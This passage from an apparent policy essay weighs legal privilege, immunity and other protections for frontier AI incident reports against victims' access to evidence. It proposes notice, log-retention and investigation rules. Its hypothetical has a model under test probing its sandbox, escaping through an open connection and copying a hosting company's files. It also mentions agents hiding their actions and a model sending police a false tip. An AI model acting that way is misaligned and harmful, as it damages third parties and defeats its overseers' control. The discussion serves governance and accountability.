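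| Reporting privilege | Yes, but only in cases against the developer that filed the report | None | None |
| Immunity for sharing | None stated, though the privilege would defeat most claims over the filed report | None | Extends the 2015 law's protection for technical cyber warnings |
| Preemption | None | Displaces state rules on incident reporting, disclosure and audits; most negligence claims survive | Displaces state laws on model development for three years; common-law claims survive |
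| Enforcement forbearance | Governments cannot use the report against the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty; federal agencies can also use it to prevent danger | None | For volunteered information, but probably not for required incident reports |

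## Should frontier AI incident reports receive these protections?

A protection that helps an honest reporter may disadvantage people who had no part in the reporting. A single hypothetical case is the easiest way to see how much each side gains or loses.

### One break-in under four sets of rules

A developer is testing whether its new model can hack, and has hired a contractor to build a test environment with no internet connection. On Monday, a monitor warns that the model is probing the environment's boundaries. The staff on duty let the test continue. On Wednesday, the model finds an open connection, breaks into a hosting company and copies its customers' files.

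The developer files a report with whichever body the law designates. In it, the developer describes Monday's warning, explains why staff ignored it, and blames the contractor for leaving the connection open. The developer honestly believes this accusation, but it is false. The developer also emails a short alert to five other developers, naming the contractor but leaving out Monday's warning. The host sues the developer for negligence, the contractor sues it for defamation, and a state attorney general opens an investigation.

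| Law | The host's negligence suit | The contractor's defamation suit | The attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special law | The host obtains the report and can show it to the jury | Probably fails, because the mistake was honest and the readers had a legitimate interest | Can use the report |
| Privilege like the Patient Safety Act's | The host has to rely on logs and witnesses | Fails, because the contractor cannot use the report and the developer must take names out of the email | Cannot use the report |
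| Immunity like the pilot-records statute's | The host obtains the report and can show it to the jury | The court dismisses it if the contractor has signed a release | Can use the report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The host can use the email but not the filed report | Probably fails over the email, for the same reasons as under ordinary law | Cannot use the filed report |

The host keeps its claim under all four laws, and the developer's logs should show that Monday's warning arrived. But the logs may not show why staff ignored it. The monitor may have raised ten false alarms that week, or a manager may have wanted results by Friday. A jury would treat those reasons very differently, and the report may be the only written record of the real one.

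The contractor probably loses in every row, so immunity mostly saves an honest developer the time and cost of proving its honesty. The pilot-records model would at least let the contractor see the accusation and file a correction.

Now change one fact. The developer knew all along that one of its own employees had opened the connection.

Without a special law, the contractor has a good defamation claim over the email, because a deliberate lie defeats the common-law privilege. The host can also tell the jury that the developer invented an excuse. If the report went to a federal agency, prosecutors could charge the developer with making a false statement.

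Under the patient-safety model, the contractor still has no usable claim, because that privilege has no exception for lies. The neutral body that received the report might also pass on a false lesson, leading other developers to inspect their contractors when they should be checking which employees can open a network connection.

The pilot-records immunity would probably still bar the contractor's suit, because the supplier of a false record loses protection only if keeping the record was also a crime. If Congress dropped the requirement of a crime, the contractor could sue.

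Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the contractor could sue over the email, and the Department of Commerce could fine the developer for the filed report. But if the developer had sent no email, the contractor would have no usable proof of what the developer had said. The host could also sue the contractor alone and obtain the report for that case. The contractor would then have to defend itself against the report's accusation, but could not put that accusation before a court in its own case against the developer.

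Immunity with an exception for knowing falsehoods gives sensible results in both versions of the contractor's case. It is harder to decide whether the host should be barred from using the report, since the host did nothing wrong and never agreed to the reporting system.

### The case for protection

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of the case. It proposed that developers share safety information with governments, one another and independent experts. It listed legal liability as one of four obstacles for developers, along with the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation, and the fear that competitors would not take part. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind.

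They worried that reports might expose developers to more lawsuits, and that a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. The second problem is probably more serious, because a company that avoids looking for a dangerous behaviour has nothing to report, and other people may discover the behaviour only when it hurts somebody.

Kolt and colleagues suggested that regulation could protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", modeled on safe harbors in environmental and financial law. That wording fits the contractor's claim better than the host's, because the host is suing over the break-in rather than the report. It is also unclear whether the host could still use the report as evidence. Kolt and colleagues paired this protection with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Sanctions for negligence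 would be a poor fit for early warnings, because they could punish the honest developer in the invented case for checking too little before it blamed the contractor.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI, has spent eight years trying to get companies to contribute. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he reports that companies have not shared as he hoped, and he largely blames the risk of legal discovery. He points to a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, when roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt people creates evidence that plaintiffs could use in the next such case.

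McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a way that does not increase liability. This should make a company's products safer, but other developers would learn nothing from it. Congress therefore has a good reason to consider protecting shared reports, since a cautious company can already legally learn from its mistakes in private and needs some reason to share them.

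The Frontier Model Forum argued in a May 2026 brief that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum's members would benefit from the protections it wants, but outside researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) raise a related concern in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They predict that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

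GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. Most of its six other recommendations would give developers more duties. The other recommendations include mandatory reports of near misses, independent investigations of serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and checks that companies fix what went wrong. Legal protection is easier to defend as part of that package because the public would get much more information in exchange.

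Which protection a pilot tested would determine who it harmed and how much. If one regulator promised leniency for a year, the host in the hypothetical case would lose nothing. A pilot reporting privilege would deny plaintiffs evidence, and they would not get it back even if Congress later judged the pilot a failure.

Legal protection would not address every reason AI developers don't report incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and suggests that uncertainty about what the EU law covers may partly explain this. A clearer definition might have led OpenAI to report the incident without any privilege. But LawAI also calls for stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

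### What critics fear, and how proponents can reply

Critics of a privilege worry most that it would keep evidence from plaintiffs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law on product liability. The draft's findings state that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. The draft is not about incident reports, but such exclusive access is a reason a privilege could hurt plaintiffs more in AI than in other fields. The findings also state that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to other businesses. If incident reports were privileged, a small customer or contractor could therefore end up paying for a failure that the developer had privately traced to itself.

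Proponents can still argue that plaintiffs lose nothing if the company would not otherwise have written the report. That argument is doubtful for a break-in like the host's, because the developer would have to find out how its agent escaped before it could safely run the test again. It is more convincing for near misses, which a busy company can ignore.

A privilege could also weaken deterrence by making carelessness harder to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also proposed strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm without proof of carelessness, to give them "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". A privilege would reduce that incentive. Suppose the host lost $50 million and would have a 70 percent chance of winning with the report, but only 40 percent without it. Without the report, a fair settlement would fall from about $35 million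 to about $20 million. The developer would save about $15 million and have that much less reason to pay for precautions that could have prevented the break-in.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that courts are slow and poorly equipped for these cases, and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation into what went wrong. If so, the public may learn more from a protected report than from a lawsuit, which partly supports the case for protection. But a settlement can deter carelessness without explaining the incident, because the developer still has to pay, and the amount depends on the evidence. Immunity for sharing a report does not weaken this deterrent, because it does not affect what the host can prove.

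Critics may also suspect that companies will seek more than protection for reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore use its published reports to help avoid paying the victims. Proponents of a reporting privilege can fairly answer that they are asking for something different, but Congress could make this clear by expressly preserving lawsuits over the harm itself.

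Developers may not need protection. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. Good records can help a company that took care, but they are much less helpful to one whose staff ignored a warning, even though other developers may most need to read that company's report.

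The Frontier Model Forum's experience offers critics some support. Its members have been sharing information under a contract since 2025, without needing a new statute, and the Forum says the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements. But that claim comes from the Forum itself, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of how companies were using the agreement were unclear. A company can also share everything the agreement covers without admitting that its staff handled an alert badly, so the Forum's success does not show that members would share admissions like that.

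### Do aviation, medicine and cybersecurity fit?

NASA can protect a pilot by removing her name, because thousands of other pilots file reports in the same month. The Frontier Model Forum has tested its sharing with only six companies. A member that received an anonymous report would know it came from one of the other five, and a detail such as the name of an internal test might reveal which one. Kolt and colleagues recognised this difficulty and proposed removing names mainly from reports that go to other developers and outside experts, while trusted government recipients would know who wrote them.

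Anonymity would help even less if an outsider had suffered harm, since the host in the invented case needs to know whose agent broke in. Developers would therefore depend more on legal protection than pilots do. This supports giving them immunity for honest mistakes in warnings to one another, but it does not settle whether victims should lose access to the report.

Victims of AI incidents also have less access to evidence than patients do. A patient knows which hospital treated her and has a right to see her chart. The host has no contract with the developer and may not know that an AI agent was involved. It can learn from its own servers how the agent got in and what it copied, but Monday's warning is on the developer's computers. After an airline crash, investigators can recover the flight recorders, but nobody has a comparable right to collect an AI developer's logs before deciding whether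 the developer did anything wrong.

Cybersecurity law fits AI incidents worst when a developer's own agent carries out an attack. Congress designed the law's protections mainly for the victims of attacks, but in this case the same wording protects the company responsible for the agent.

The lack of agreed safety standards makes the choice harder. In a malpractice case, an expert can explain what a competent surgeon would have done, so the jury may not need the hospital's internal review to see that this surgeon fell short. It is much harder to find an expert who can say as confidently how many alerts a competent AI developer would investigate before stopping a test. The host would therefore rely heavily on the developer's assessment of its mistake, and losing that assessment would hurt the host more than losing a hospital's review would hurt a patient.

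Developers could reply that missing standards make protection more necessary, because a frank sentence about a missed alert is more dangerous to write when nobody knows what a jury will consider reasonable. Both arguments are sound, so missing standards do not clearly favour either side. Hoefer points out that a body of incident reports could help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones, and help insurers and standards bodies learn which precautions work. A privilege that kept every lesson secret would therefore delay the standards that would reduce the need for it.

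Aviation reports often come from individual workers. A pilot can lose her licence over a mistake, has little control over the airline's safety budget, and will probably die if the plane crashes. An AI developer is a company that decides how many people watch its tests and how quickly to run them, and liability is meant to influence those decisions.

McGregor argues that the first failure should be a chance to learn, not a reason to punish anyone. That principle suits an engineer on duty better than the company that decided how many alerts she had to handle. A law could follow it by protecting employees from retaliation and personal liability for honest mistakes, while leaving the company responsible for the harm. The privilege in Moran's bill does nearly the reverse, protecting the company but not the engineer.

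Medicine is probably the closest of the three models, since hospitals report their own mistakes and outsiders suffer the harm. But its privilege is fair only when somebody keeps a separate record that the injured person can see.

### Designing a narrower protection

Congress could protect reports of near misses and leave reports of harmful incidents subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. A near miss has no victim, so protecting the report doesn't deprive anyone of evidence for an existing claim.

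A warning that counts as a near miss can later lead to harm, as Monday's did on Wednesday. If the developer had reported it on Tuesday, the report would have been privileged, even though it would have been excellent evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A statute could let the host prove when the developer filed the report and what hazard it described, while keeping the analysis of causes out of court. That would give developers a strong reason to fix the hazards they report, but it would also give a developer that did not intend to fix a hazard a reason not to report it.

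GovAI recommends mandatory reporting, which could close that gap. The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad reporting duties would produce many minor reports and might discourage voluntary sharing, so it would generally keep reporting of lower-risk events voluntary. Congress could require reports of a few clear events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and leave other reporting voluntary.

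McGregor proposes that governments start with security incidents, because governments already have established ways to collect security data and companies object less. This would cover the host's case and be easier to get through Congress. But it would leave out events like Anthropic's visa applications, from which developers may learn just as much about how their models misbehave.

The developer should have to preserve its logs to receive any privilege, and should lose the privilege for an incident if it deletes them. The host could then use the logs to prove what happened without the report. The law would have to specify how long to keep them. Storage could be expensive for a company running thousands of agents, but a year would often be too short. Under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, for example, victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue.

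**Notice to victims.** A privilege should also depend on whether the developer told the people its agent harmed. The notice should say what the agent did, which systems it entered, and when the developer received its first warning, and victims should be free to use it in court. A developer's lawyer would dislike this requirement, but without the notice, victims might never know to ask about the warning.

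The starting point for a notice deadline is hard to choose. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip soon after detecting it, but more than two months after its model sent the tip. If the deadline ran from detection, a developer that seldom checked its logs would get more time. If it ran from the incident, a developer that had looked carefully could still miss the deadline because its agent had hidden its actions. Starting at detection is fairer, provided the law separately requires reasonable monitoring.

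**Prompt and complete reports.** Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a fast report would interfere with the response, the law could require a simple notice first and a full account once the company has resolved the incident. Their questions about the Hugging Face break-in would make a good checklist for the full account. They ask how well the company had secured the test environment, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how the company detected the problem, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and whether any harm was continuing.

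If protection depended on completeness, plaintiffs would search each report for a missing detail and argue that the developer had forfeited its privilege, so even honest companies could not rely on the protection. An agency could avoid most of these disputes by sending back incomplete reports and certifying the ones it accepts. The certificate should not protect a developer that deliberately misled the agency. For voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers instead pay a deposit and gradually get it back for taking part in good faith. This would avoid court disputes over privilege, but the deposits would have to be large to influence companies this rich.

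**Independent investigation.** If someone other than the developer investigated serious incidents, the host would lose less by being unable to use the developer's report. Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose that developers form and jointly own a mutual insurer, through which they would review one another's incidents. Because members would share the cost of accidents, they would have good reason to find out why accidents happen. But the reviewers would also be the developer's competitors, and as owners of the insurer they would have little reason to help the host prove its claim.

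A government investigator could look more neutral, but not automatically. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs independence, secure systems, technical skill and the power to act. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. According to Hoefer, the White House task force has also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing how developers will report incidents to the government. A developer might reasonably worry that a candid report to either would become a political problem, and others might worry that a company on good terms with the president would get a gentler investigation.

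Arnold and Llerena argue that after the Hugging Face break-in, many of the most useful questions came from outsiders, including academics and employees of rival developers, who discussed the facts in public. Confidential reports would prevent that discussion unless somebody published a summary. The investigator should write it, because a developer would leave out anything embarrassing if it knew plaintiffs would read the summary. In the invented case, the investigator could explain that staff had ignored an alert after many false alarms, but withhold the contractor's name until someone had confirmed who opened the connection. Congress could keep the investigator's conclusions about the cause out of damages suits, as it does for plane crashes, while leaving the underlying evidence available.

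An expiry date would make Congress reconsider the privilege after seeing some results. The White House task force recommended 12 months of leniency, according to Shorouk News, but that would be too short. With so few developers, a year might produce only a handful of serious reports, and lawsuits over those incidents would barely have started. Five years would be more useful. Reports filed before the privilege expires should stay protected afterward, because an engineer deciding how frankly to describe a mistake cannot know how Congress will vote five years later.
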